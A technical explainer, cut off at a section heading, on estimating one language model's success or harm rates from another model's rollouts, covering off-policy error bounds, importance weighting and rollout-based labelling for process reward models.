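# Using one model's rollouts to estimate the value of another model's behaviour

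## Target models, proxy models and what a value is

Evaluators often want to know how an AI model will do from some point onward, such as how often it will correctly finish a half-solved problem or how often its next reply in a conversation will do harm. The direct method is to run the model from that point many times and count the outcomes, but evaluators often have a different model continue from there, or reuse text that a different model wrote. The model whose behaviour they want to estimate is the target model. The model that supplies some or all of the text, outcomes or scores in its place is the proxy model, which some papers call a surrogate. How accurate the estimate is for the target depends on how much the two models differ and on what the proxy supplied.

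### Policies, prefixes and rollouts

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output in each context, so a language model is a policy. The output can also be a whole reasoning step, a reply or an action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply the term to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. One of their test environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the context is the shopping instruction and all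 pages and actions so far, and the next output is a search query or a click on a button such as "buy now".

The text or actions so far form the prefix. A rollout is one sampled continuation, from the prefix to the end of the task or conversation. Since chance enters into each rollout, the same model can start twice from the same prefix and finish once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The value of a prefix is the average outcome over a named model's rollouts from it, whether that outcome is success, harm or some other reward. For reasoning problems, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, define it as

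value = Pr(final answer is correct | prefix, π)

where π is the policy that continues. Nobody can observe this probability directly. The usual estimate comes from sampling N continuations with π and counting the K that end correctly, which gives K/N.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines how the value changes during failed solutions. The researchers collected failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and had the same model continue 16 times from each cut. In the attempts they plot, the value was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low, so the model could still have recovered for some time before the drop. Estimates from 16 rollouts are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.125 when the true value is 0.5, but noise is unlikely to explain a sharp and lasting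 drop.

A step's advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, for a given model. Value and advantage can rank steps differently. Suppose a model would finish a nearly complete solution correctly 90% of the time, and a careless step lowers that to 70%. That step has an advantage of −0.2, while a step that raises a poor attempt from 5% to 25% has an advantage of +0.2, even though the value after it is much lower. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) makes the same distinction, because the value after a step reflects both how good the step is and how good the position was before it.

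### Every value belongs to a named model

The same half-finished solution has a different value for a strong model than for a weak one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by defining a partial solution's success probability "under a language model", and adds that success also depends on the inference method. So specifying the model includes specifying the settings that affect its output, such as the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are.

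*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on the 5,000 competition-style mathematics problems in the MATH test set. Google's Gemma-3-4B wrote full solutions, and the researchers cut each one at 25%, 50% and 75% of its total log-probability, not of its length. Two other models, Gemma-3-1B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, each completed every opening once.

| Opening written by Gemma-3-4B | Correct when Gemma-3-1B finishes | Correct when LLaMA-3.1-8B finishes |
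|---|---|---|
| None (the model solves alone) | 36.28% | 47.76% |
| Up to the 25% cut | 41.76% | 43.60% |
| Up to the 50% cut | 49.86% | 53.24% |
| Up to the 75% cut | 55.26% | 63.80% |

At the last cut, the same openings have a value 8.5 points higher for LLaMA-3.1-8B than for Gemma-3-1B. The top two rows also bear on advantage, because they show that the same text can help one model on average and hinder another. Continuing from the first part of the solution instead of solving alone raised Gemma-3-1B's success rate by 5.5 points and lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's by 4.2. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each figure is at most 0.7 points, which rules out chance as the main explanation. The prompt may account for part of the change, because Lu and colleagues used one template for solving alone and another for continuing.

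The completer (the model that continues from a prefix) matters less when the prefix leaves it little to do. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning of three stronger models to four weaker ones. Alone, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems. Given a stronger model's complete reasoning, they came on average within 0.17 points of that model's own score. When they were given partial reasoning and had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the answer appeared, so they had to work out the rest themselves. (Both percentages cover only runs where the stronger model was right and the weaker one was right at least once.) Two completers can still differ on a long prefix. In the table above, the gap between them grows from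 1.8 points at the first cut to 8.5 at the last.

### Where a second model can enter

An estimate of how a target behaves in use has three ingredients: a collection of prefixes, a policy that continues from them and a score for each result. Put together,

average outcome = average over prefixes h from D of [ average over continuations y from π of r(h, y) ]

where D is the collection, π the policy and r the score. For a faithful estimate, D should hold the situations the target will meet, π should be the target, and r should measure the outcome that matters. A proxy can take over any of these, or it can stay out of the formula and only decide which cases to test.

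*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replays old conversations using a new model. Qiao and colleagues study step labelling, which grades each reasoning step by the success rate of rollouts. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses an open model to score the actions of closed agents. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to choose the test questions for a larger one.

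| What the proxy does | Real case | The proxy's part | The target's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the prefix | Replayed conversations (Williams and colleagues) | An already deployed model wrote the earlier replies | An unreleased model writes the next reply |
| Writes the continuation | Step labelling (Qiao and colleagues) | A strong model finishes each partial solution | A weaker model later writes the solutions that the labels help to judge |
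| Scores the result | Checking a closed agent's actions (Zhao and colleagues) | A small open model rates each action | The closed agent proposes the action |
| Chooses the cases | Test selection (Liu, Liu and colleagues) | A smaller model sorts the questions | A larger model answers the chosen ones |

When the proxy wrote only the prefix and the target wrote the continuation, the value at each prefix is the target's own. But the target might have steered the conversation somewhere else. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) reports an experiment which suggests that the earlier turns can matter a good deal. In a task where a model asks about a user's tastes and then recommends a film, two Google models of different strength finished each other's conversations. Conversations where the weaker model took the last turn scored 11% lower than the stronger model's own, and those where the stronger model took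 it scored 13% higher than the weaker model's own. The paper concludes that the final turn is important. But the two kinds of mixed conversation scored almost the same, 75.2% and 75.7%, so the choice of model for the earlier turns mattered about as much.

If the proxy writes the continuation, the evaluator measures the proxy's value rather than the target's. The same problem arises when an evaluator reuses replies from a fixed dataset. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) contrasts such off-policy evaluation with on-policy evaluation, in which the model under test generates its own responses, and bounds the gap between the two by a distance between the response distributions. Some behaviour is visible only on-policy. For example, an evaluator cannot tell from two ready-made replies to an unclear request how often the target would have asked a clarifying question.

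A proxy that only scores the target's text uses its own judgement in place of the outcome. In the set-up of Zhao and colleagues, the small model receives the agent's input and its proposed action. One score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another is the probability it gives to the values the agent filled in, such as a date or an account number. Neither score is the agent's success rate, and only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether either tracks success.

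Choosing which cases to mark is by far the safest role for a proxy model. Liu, Liu and colleagues have the small model answer every question in a pool ten times and group the questions by how much its answers vary. They divide the marking budget among the groups, draw questions at random within each, and mark the target's own answers. They then weight each group's average by the group's size. Suppose the proxy puts 800 of 1,000 questions in a consistent group and 200 in an inconsistent one, and the target fails 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. The estimated failure rate centres on 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20, which is the true rate for the pool. If the proxy had sorted the questions at random, both groups would have failure rates near 20% and the estimate would still centre on 0.20. A poor proxy therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A good one reduced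 the marking needed for equal precision by 22.9% on average. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper, had already reduced the computation needed for this approach by setting up the proxy once from a small random sample and not retraining it during the test.

### Why anyone substitutes a model

The most common reason to use a proxy model instead of the target is cost. Large models are expensive to run, and expert marking can cost even more. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that a live run of an agent uses up paid model calls and can also have irreversible side effects. An evaluator may reasonably decline to give a possibly dangerous target real tools just to see how often it misuses them.

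In other cases, the target model can't be measured directly. An unreleased model has no user conversations to sample, so OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and generates a new one with the model it plans to release. Outsiders often can't see a model's output probabilities, because many commercial services hide them. They could repeat a question and check whether the answer changes, but Zhao and colleagues found little variation in two closed models, where 94% to 96% of repeated calls gave identical results.

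A company may already have thousands of logged agent runs and want to use them to estimate how well a new agent would perform. This is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's value from data that another policy generated. The logs may come from several models and prompts, and the company may have since deleted some of the models.

An evaluator's reason for using a proxy model also limits what they can later do about its mismatch with the target. A developer with an unreleased model can sample from it freely and read its probabilities. A customer of a closed model can sample from it but can't see its probabilities, and the owner of old logs may be unable to do either with the model that produced them.

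### A worked example with three steps left

Take a task in which every remaining step has to be right and no later step can repair a mistake. The proxy gets each step right with probability 0.95 and the target with probability 0.80, independently of the steps before. With three steps left, the values of the same prefix are

proxy: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

target: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.512

The example is simplified. Real models sometimes catch their own errors, and some steps are harder than others. But it still shows the problem with letting the proxy finish and reporting the result as the target's. An evaluator who does this will predict a 14% failure rate, when the target fails 49% of the time. More rollouts do not help, because they only make the estimate of the proxy's success rate, 0.857, more precise.

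The advantage of a step also differs between the two models. After one correct step, two remain, and the value rises to 0.903 for the proxy and 0.640 for the target. The step's advantage is about 0.045 for the proxy and 0.128 for the target, nearly three times as large.

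## How a difference between models becomes an error in the estimate

In the three-step example, letting the proxy finish overestimates the target's success rate by 0.345 (0.857 against 0.512). This error accumulates over the steps. Wherever the target chooses differently from the proxy, that choice raises or lowers the chance of success by an amount that depends on the prefix.

### The performance difference lemma

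A result from reinforcement learning theory, the performance difference lemma, adds these costs and gains up exactly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, apply it to language models in a form with a fixed number of steps, T:

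target's value − proxy's value = sum over steps t = 1 to T of [ average of A(h, a) over the target's rollouts ]

In each term, h is the prefix of the target's trajectory before step t, and a is the step the target takes there. A(h, a) is the proxy's advantage for that step, computed as if the proxy took every later step.

We can prove the lemma by listing the proxy's value at every prefix of one of the target's rollouts, from the starting prefix to the end. The last value is the actual outcome, because nothing is left to do. The changes between consecutive values therefore add up to the outcome minus the proxy's starting value. Each change is the proxy's advantage for the step taken, though only on average if a tool or a user replies between steps. Averaging over many of the target's rollouts turns the outcome into the target's value, which gives the lemma.

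In the three-step example, a correct choice at the first step raises the proxy's value from 0.857 to 0.903, and a mistake lowers it to zero. The target chooses correctly 80% of the time, so its average proxy advantage at that step is 0.8 × 0.045 − 0.2 × 0.857 = −0.135. After a mistake, the value stays at zero, so later steps add nothing.

| Step | Chance that the target gets this far without a mistake | Average proxy advantage of the target's step | Contribution |
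|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.135 | −0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.143 | −0.114 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.150 | −0.096 |

The contributions add up to −0.345, which is 0.512 − 0.857.

The lemma holds however different the two models are, but it is of little use for correcting the estimate because it requires rollouts from the target model. An evaluator who has those can count the successes directly. The lemma is useful here for explaining where the error comes from and whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

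### How large the gap can get

To put an upper limit on the gap without running the target, an evaluator needs a measure of how differently the two models choose. One such measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible next step. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of next steps. In the running example, the options are a right step and a wrong one, and the models' probabilities differ by 0.15 on each, so the distance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15.

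Suppose that this distance is at most e at every prefix and that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

| target's value − proxy's value | ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T

The proof uses a coupling, which runs the two models side by side with shared random draws so that they agree as often as possible while each still behaves as it would alone.

1. Start both models from the same prefix. For every possible next step, take the smaller of the two probabilities. These add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, so to at least 1 − e. With that total probability, give both models the same step. Otherwise, draw each model's step from whatever probability it has left over. Each model still takes every step with its original probability.
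2. As long as the two texts are identical, the models face the same prefix and the procedure repeats. If a tool or a user replies in between, give both models the same reply. The chance that the texts are still identical after T steps is at least (1 − e)^T.
3. Identical texts have identical outcomes, and different texts have outcomes at most 1 apart. The average outcomes therefore differ by no more than the chance that the texts differ, which is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T.

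Kakade and Langford consider a policy that, at each step, follows a new rule with probability α and an old rule otherwise. They use the same expression, 1 − (1 − α)^t, for the chance that the policy departs from the old rule at least once in t steps.

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. If the proxy never fails and the target makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, their values differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T. When the whole reply counts as one step, the bound is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over replies. Razeghi's bound is twice as large, but the factor of two is necessary only for losses that can be negative as well as positive.

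The bound is too loose to help with long tasks. With e = 0.15, it allows a gap of 0.386 over three steps, fairly close to the actual 0.345. Over twenty steps it allows 0.961, which rules out almost nothing. If every token counts as a step, keeping the bound below 0.1 over 4,096 tokens requires a distance of at most 0.000026 at every prefix, and two separately trained models will not be that close.

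*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound that uses average distances instead of the worst case: the total variation distance between two models' distributions over complete texts is at most the sum of the average distances at each step, measured on prefixes that the sampling model (here, the proxy) wrote. An evaluator who can read both models' probabilities can estimate this sum from the proxy's rollouts alone. But an average can hide a large difference at a rare prefix. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs two policies that agree everywhere except at one prefix, which occurs with probability p. As p shrinks, their average divergence goes to zero, while the divergence at that prefix stays the same. So closeness on ordinary requests is weak evidence of closeness on the unusual ones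 that often interest safety evaluators.

### Twenty steps, and rare outcomes

With more steps left, the difference between the two values and the ratio between them behave quite differently.

| Steps left | Proxy's value | Target's value | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.512 | 0.345 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.630 | 0.134 | 0.496 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.0115 | 0.347 | 31 |
| 60 | 0.046 | 0.0000015 | 0.046 | 30,000 |

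Suppose a task requires every step to succeed, and the proxy succeeds at each step with probability 0.95 and the target with probability 0.80. The difference between their success rates on the whole task is nearly the same at three steps as at twenty, with a peak at nine. The ratio of the proxy's rate to the target's grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, with every step. At sixty steps, the proxy succeeds about once in 22 attempts and the target about once in 650,000, but the estimate may look good because the difference is only 0.046.

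This matters most for rare events, where evaluators usually care about the ratio. If "success" in the table means completing a twenty-step cyberattack, the proxy's rollouts overstate the target's success rate 31-fold. Underestimates are more dangerous. If the target gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations and the proxy once in 100,000, the two rates differ by only 0.00099, and the models could pass almost any general test of similarity. But over a million conversations, the evaluator would expect 10 harmful replies and the target would give 1,000. A total variation bound limits only the absolute error. Even the tightest bound that could hold here, 0.00099, is consistent with any target harm rate from zero to 1 in 1,000.

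### Which way the estimate errs

The sign of the error follows from the lemma. If the target's steps are on average worse than the proxy's at every prefix the target reaches, as measured by the proxy's value function, then every term is negative and the proxy overstates the target's success. This usually happens when a more able model finishes the work of a less able one. Similarly, a safer proxy understates the target's harm rate because it avoids harm where the target would not.

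A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee the sign of the error at a particular prefix, and it is a poor guide to the error's size. In the relay experiment by Lu and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B led Gemma-3-1B by 11.5 points when each worked alone, but by only 1.8 at the first cut.

Differences in ability and caution can also offset each other. Suppose a model causes harm only if it agrees to try a harmful task and then succeeds. A skilled but cautious proxy agrees 5% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, for a harm rate of 4%. A less skilled and less cautious target agrees 40% of the time and then succeeds 10% of the time, which also gives 4%. The estimate is correct, but only by coincidence. If the developer later makes the target as skilled as the proxy without making it more cautious, its harm rate rises to 32%. An evaluator could notice the problem by measuring the attempt and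 success rates separately, but not by measuring only the overall harm rate.

### When a ranking survives and when it reverses

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which of several prefixes is better, for example to choose the most promising partial solution. The estimated values can then be badly wrong without changing the choice. In the running example, a prefix with three steps left has a higher value than one with twenty left under both models. The proxy's values are 0.857 and 0.358, and the target's are 0.512 and 0.0115. The order would be the same for any two models with a fixed success rate per step, because fewer remaining steps are always better. More generally, the proxy ranks prefixes correctly whenever a higher value for the proxy always goes with a higher value for the target.

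That condition fails when prefixes require different skills. Suppose prefix A needs only one hard trick to solve the problem. The proxy finds this trick 90% of the time and the target finds it 5% of the time. Prefix B needs three routine steps, as before.

| Prefix | What remains | Proxy's value | Target's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One hard trick | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| B | Three routine steps | 0.857 | 0.512 |

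The proxy does slightly better from A, but the target does about ten times better from B. An evaluator who follows the proxy's ranking would therefore start the target from A, where it nearly always fails. The sign of an advantage can flip for the same reason. A step that turns a position like B into one like A has an advantage of +0.043 for the proxy and −0.462 for the target. With 16 rollouts from each prefix, random error would often hide the small difference between the proxy's results from A and B, but 2,000 from each would make the evaluator confident in a ranking that is wrong for the target.

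Rankings of whole policies are more robust if the evaluator uses the proxy's advantages rather than its values. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding each step by its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged. This follows from the lemma, because a policy's total reward then equals its own value minus the fixed policy's value, and the fixed policy's value is the same for every candidate. The paper also proves that rewarding each step by the value after it can select a policy whose true value is at least a third below the best.

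For example, suppose a task has two steps, and the first is a choice between left and right. Going left gives a 60% chance of success, whatever the second step is. Going right guarantees success if the second step is correct, but the proxy picks the correct one only 10% of the time. The proxy always goes left, so its value at the start is 0.6.

| Path | True success rate | Sum of the proxy's values | Sum of the proxy's advantages |
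|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, then the winning step | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 |

The values rank the worse path higher because they count the same expected success twice. The advantages rank the better path higher, and their sum of 0.4 is exactly how much better that path is than the proxy's own policy. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the advantages from data, and Jia and colleagues show that errors in these estimates matter more when the candidate policies visit situations that are rare in that data.

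### Prefixes the target would not have written

Up to this point both models have started from the same prefix. When the proxy supplies both the earlier turns of a conversation and the continuation, the total error splits into two parts:

continuation error = average over the proxy's prefixes of (proxy's value − target's value)

prefix error = (average of the target's value over the proxy's prefixes) − (average of the target's value over its own prefixes)

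Suppose conversations are either calm or heated. The proxy's conversations become heated 2% of the time, and the target's 10% of the time. The target's next reply is harmful in 0.1% of calm conversations and 5% of heated ones. For the proxy, the rates are 0.05% and 1%.

| Earlier turns by | Next reply by | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Proxy | 0.069% |
| Proxy | Target | 0.198% |
| Target | Target | 0.590% |

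Letting the target write the next reply removes the continuation error of 0.129 percentage points, but the prefix error of 0.392 points remains, and the estimate is still only a third of the true rate. How the total divides between the two errors depends on whether the evaluator first replaces the proxy with the target in the reply or in the earlier turns. If the target wrote the earlier turns and the proxy wrote the next reply, the harm rate would be 0.145%, and changing the reply would then account for most of the gap. The two differences reinforce each other here because the target reaches heated conversations more often and behaves worse in them.

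The target's value at any single prefix is the same whichever model wrote it. *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for advantages, using the fact that the prefix already contains the whole history. Using a different model to write the prefixes changes only how often each one occurs, but that can be enough to alter the result. In the paper's experiments, the final checkpoint was more likely to solve hard problems at least once in eight or more attempts when an earlier training checkpoint wrote the first half of each solution than when the final checkpoint wrote everything itself.

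An evaluator might try to correct the proxy's data with importance weights, multiplying each sampled step by the target's probability of that step divided by the proxy's. If the weight covers only the current step, it corrects the choice made at that prefix but not the prefix error. This amounts to averaging the advantages of the target's steps over the prefixes that the proxy reaches. In the running example, each of the three steps then contributes −0.135, because the proxy reaches the later steps more often than the target does. The estimate becomes 0.857 − 0.406 = 0.451, while the true value is 0.512. For twenty steps, the same calculation gives 0.358 − 1.132 = −0.774, which is impossible for a success rate.

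*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-token example. The first token is either b or c, and after c both models always write h. Suppose h is harmful, and the proxy starts with c half the time but the target only once in a million. Because both models give h the same probability after c, the weight on h is exactly 1 and doesn't reveal the mismatch. Yet h appears in half of the proxy's rollouts and almost none of the target's.

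Yang and colleagues prove that the mismatch between two models' prefixes cannot shrink as the text gets longer, because every longer prefix contains the shorter one. Hu and colleagues show that the error remaining after single-step weighting is at most 2 × M × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)², where M is the largest possible advantage and e_t is the largest total variation distance at step t. If the distance is similar at every step, this bound grows with the square of the length. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens with a very small divergence at each, the classical bound is 1,677, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. Their own best bound for such a case is between 4 and 8, depending on the assumptions, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

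Those are worst cases, and the actual error can be much smaller when the two models are closely related. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) studies a small model trained on text written by an older copy of itself. The paper splits the resulting bias in the training updates into parts that come from the prefix, the continuation, the sampled token and incomplete records of the older copy's probabilities. Weighting removes the token part, except where very large weights are capped, but leaves the prefix part. On the smaller of the two models tested, the bias left after weighting was too small to distinguish from random noise. But the two copies were at most 40 training steps apart, so this is only weak evidence that the error would be small for models from different developers.

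An exact correction must also account for the prefix. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) both derive a weight that is the product of the probability ratios of all the earlier steps. This product can vary enormously over a long text.

### Behaviour the proxy never produces

Reweighting the rollouts cannot correct for a behaviour that never appears in them. If the proxy produces a behaviour with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This chance is zero for any N if q is zero, and only about 0.1% for a million rollouts if q is one in a billion. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but common sampling settings discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which makes some texts impossible.

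Kakade and Langford give an example of a behaviour that is possible but too unlikely to observe in practice. An agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal at one end. Two of its three actions move it away from the goal, and the third moves it closer. With a row of length 50, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. An evaluator who used this agent as a proxy for one that always moves towards the goal would see no successes in any feasible number of rollouts, even though the target succeeds every time.

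If 10,000 independent rollouts from the proxy contain no harmful reply, the proxy's harm rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the target's harm rate could still be anything. The proxy's rollouts would look the same whether the target never produces harmful replies or produces them in 30% of its rollouts, so no statistical method that uses only the proxy's rollouts can distinguish the two cases. To rule out this ambiguity, the evaluator needs what statisticians call overlap, meaning that anything the target may do also has a fair probability under the proxy. The evaluator cannot confirm overlap from the proxy's rollouts alone.

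## Labelling reasoning steps with another model's completions

A process reward model grades each step of a solution, and training one requires many steps with known grades. Human grades are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with the results of a completer's rollouts. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, developed nearly the same method at the same time, mainly for logic problems. They warned that the grades depend heavily on the ability of the completing model. The technique is still widely used, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents it as a basic way to avoid paying for human step labels.

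### The procedure

1. A model writes solutions to problems whose final answers are known. In *Math-Shepherd*, the writers had 7 and 13 billion parameters.
2. Software cuts each solution after every step, which gives one prefix per step.
3. From each prefix, the completer samples K rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts from LLemma-7B, an open model trained on mathematical text.
4. Software compares the final answers with the known one and counts the correct ones, c.
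5. The developers train the process reward model to predict a label computed from c.

There are two common labels:

soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Suppose a school has 12 classes of 25 pupils, 40% of the pupils walk to school, and the task is to find how many don't walk. The right answer is 180. A model writes the solution below, and a completer writes eight continuations from each step.

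| Step | Correct finishes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 25 = 300 pupils | 8 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 40% of 300 is 120, so 120 walk | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 300 − 120 = 190 do not walk | 2 | 0.250 | 1 |
| The answer is 190 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 |

The third step is wrong, but the completer corrected it in two of the eight rollouts, so the hard labels place the first error one step too late. The soft labels, however, drop sharply at the third step.

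Labelling every step of a ten-step solution this way takes 80 rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier method, OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first wrong step. The search tests the middle of the solution, moves to the later half if any rollout succeeds and to the earlier half if none does, and repeats. A sixteen-step solution then needs about four tests instead of sixteen. The shortcut relies on the number of successful rollouts staying at zero once it has reached zero.

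### What the label measures

The soft label estimates the completer's value at that prefix. It does not measure whether the step is correct or how likely the model that wrote the solution is to finish it correctly. In the running example, the proxy's rollouts give a correct prefix with three steps left an average soft label of 0.857. The target's chance of success from that prefix is 0.512, and a correctness label would be 1.

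*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. Rollouts produce labels for the second kind. Using these labels to mark steps as correct or incorrect leads to two kinds of error.

A false bad label marks a correct step as wrong because the completer failed afterwards. With twenty steps left, each rollout from the weaker model in the running example has a 1.15% chance of success, so there is a 91% chance that all eight fail and a correct step gets a hard label of 0. The stronger model would give the same step a hard label of 1 about 97% of the time.

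A false good label marks a wrong step as right. It can occur because the completer repairs the mistake, as in the school problem, because two mistakes cancel out, or because the completer guesses the answer. False good labels are more likely with a strong completer, so replacing a weak completer with a strong one can exchange one kind of error for the other.

The number of rollouts matters too, because a single success is enough for a hard label of 1. If the completer reaches the right answer from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step is labelled good is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. But more rollouts also make it less likely that a good step is labelled bad. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels from a LLaMA2-70B completer with human labels for 160 steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts, and accuracy fell with more rollouts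 because more wrong steps were labelled good.

### How often the labels are wrong

Two later studies compared rollout labels with human labels on a larger scale. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a test subset of PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human-labelled steps.

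| Study | Who wrote the solutions | Completers |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Models from the Qwen and Llama families | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B |
| Xie and colleagues | An OpenAI model | Seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models, 1.5B to 32B |

Ding and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step and took the first step with no successes as the predicted error. The prediction was wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer and for 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To see how the completer's ability affected these errors, they also had each completer solve each problem 16 times from scratch. Predictions that came too early, because a correct step was labelled bad, were concentrated on problems the completer could rarely solve. Predictions that came too late, because an incorrect step was labelled good, were concentrated on problems the completer usually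 solved when it was Qwen, but were spread more evenly when it was Llama. This is good evidence that the completer's ability causes many of the errors, because the type of error changes with its success rate on the problem.

In the study by Xie and colleagues, all seven completers produced hard labels with accuracies between 61.0% and 66.5%. The 32B model was 63.1% accurate, slightly worse than a 1.5B model trained for mathematics, at 65.5%. A larger completer might produce fewer false bad labels but more false good ones, which would explain the lack of improvement, but overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Either way, a developer cannot fix the labels simply by choosing a larger completer.

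### Rollout labels against human and judge labels

Errors in labels matter less if they average out during training. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) tested this by training process reward models on different labels. For the team's new dataset, Qwen2-Math-Instruct wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct completed them. For comparison, a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step of the same solutions directly. The team also trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s published labels and on the human labels in PRM800K.

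The trained process reward models were tested in two ways. On ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so it cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each problem and the process reward model picks one, which is graded only on its final answer.

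| Training labels | Solutions | F1, school problems (GSM8K) | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| New rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

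Human labels gave the best average F1 with the least data. The comparison between the new rollouts and the judge is the most controlled, because only the labels differ. The human labels cover different problems and solutions, so label quality may not explain all of their advantage.

The model trained on the new rollout labels did best of all on school problems but poorly on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, another of the four sets, it recognised only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained model. It reported a nonexistent error in the rest, as one would expect from training on labels that wrongly mark good steps as bad. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels had the opposite problem. It accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first wrong step in only 4% of the flawed ones.

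Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are an especially hard test, because a completer can often reach it from that step too. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and the model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

The model trained on the new rollout labels scored highest of the four on best-of-8, but the differences are small, and picking the most common answer among the eight did better than all four models, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test, which rewards a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed. A model is therefore not penalised for overlooking such flaws, and a stricter model may reject a solution that would have counted as correct. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would not notice that the model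 trained on rollout labels is bad at finding errors.

### Repairs for each kind of error

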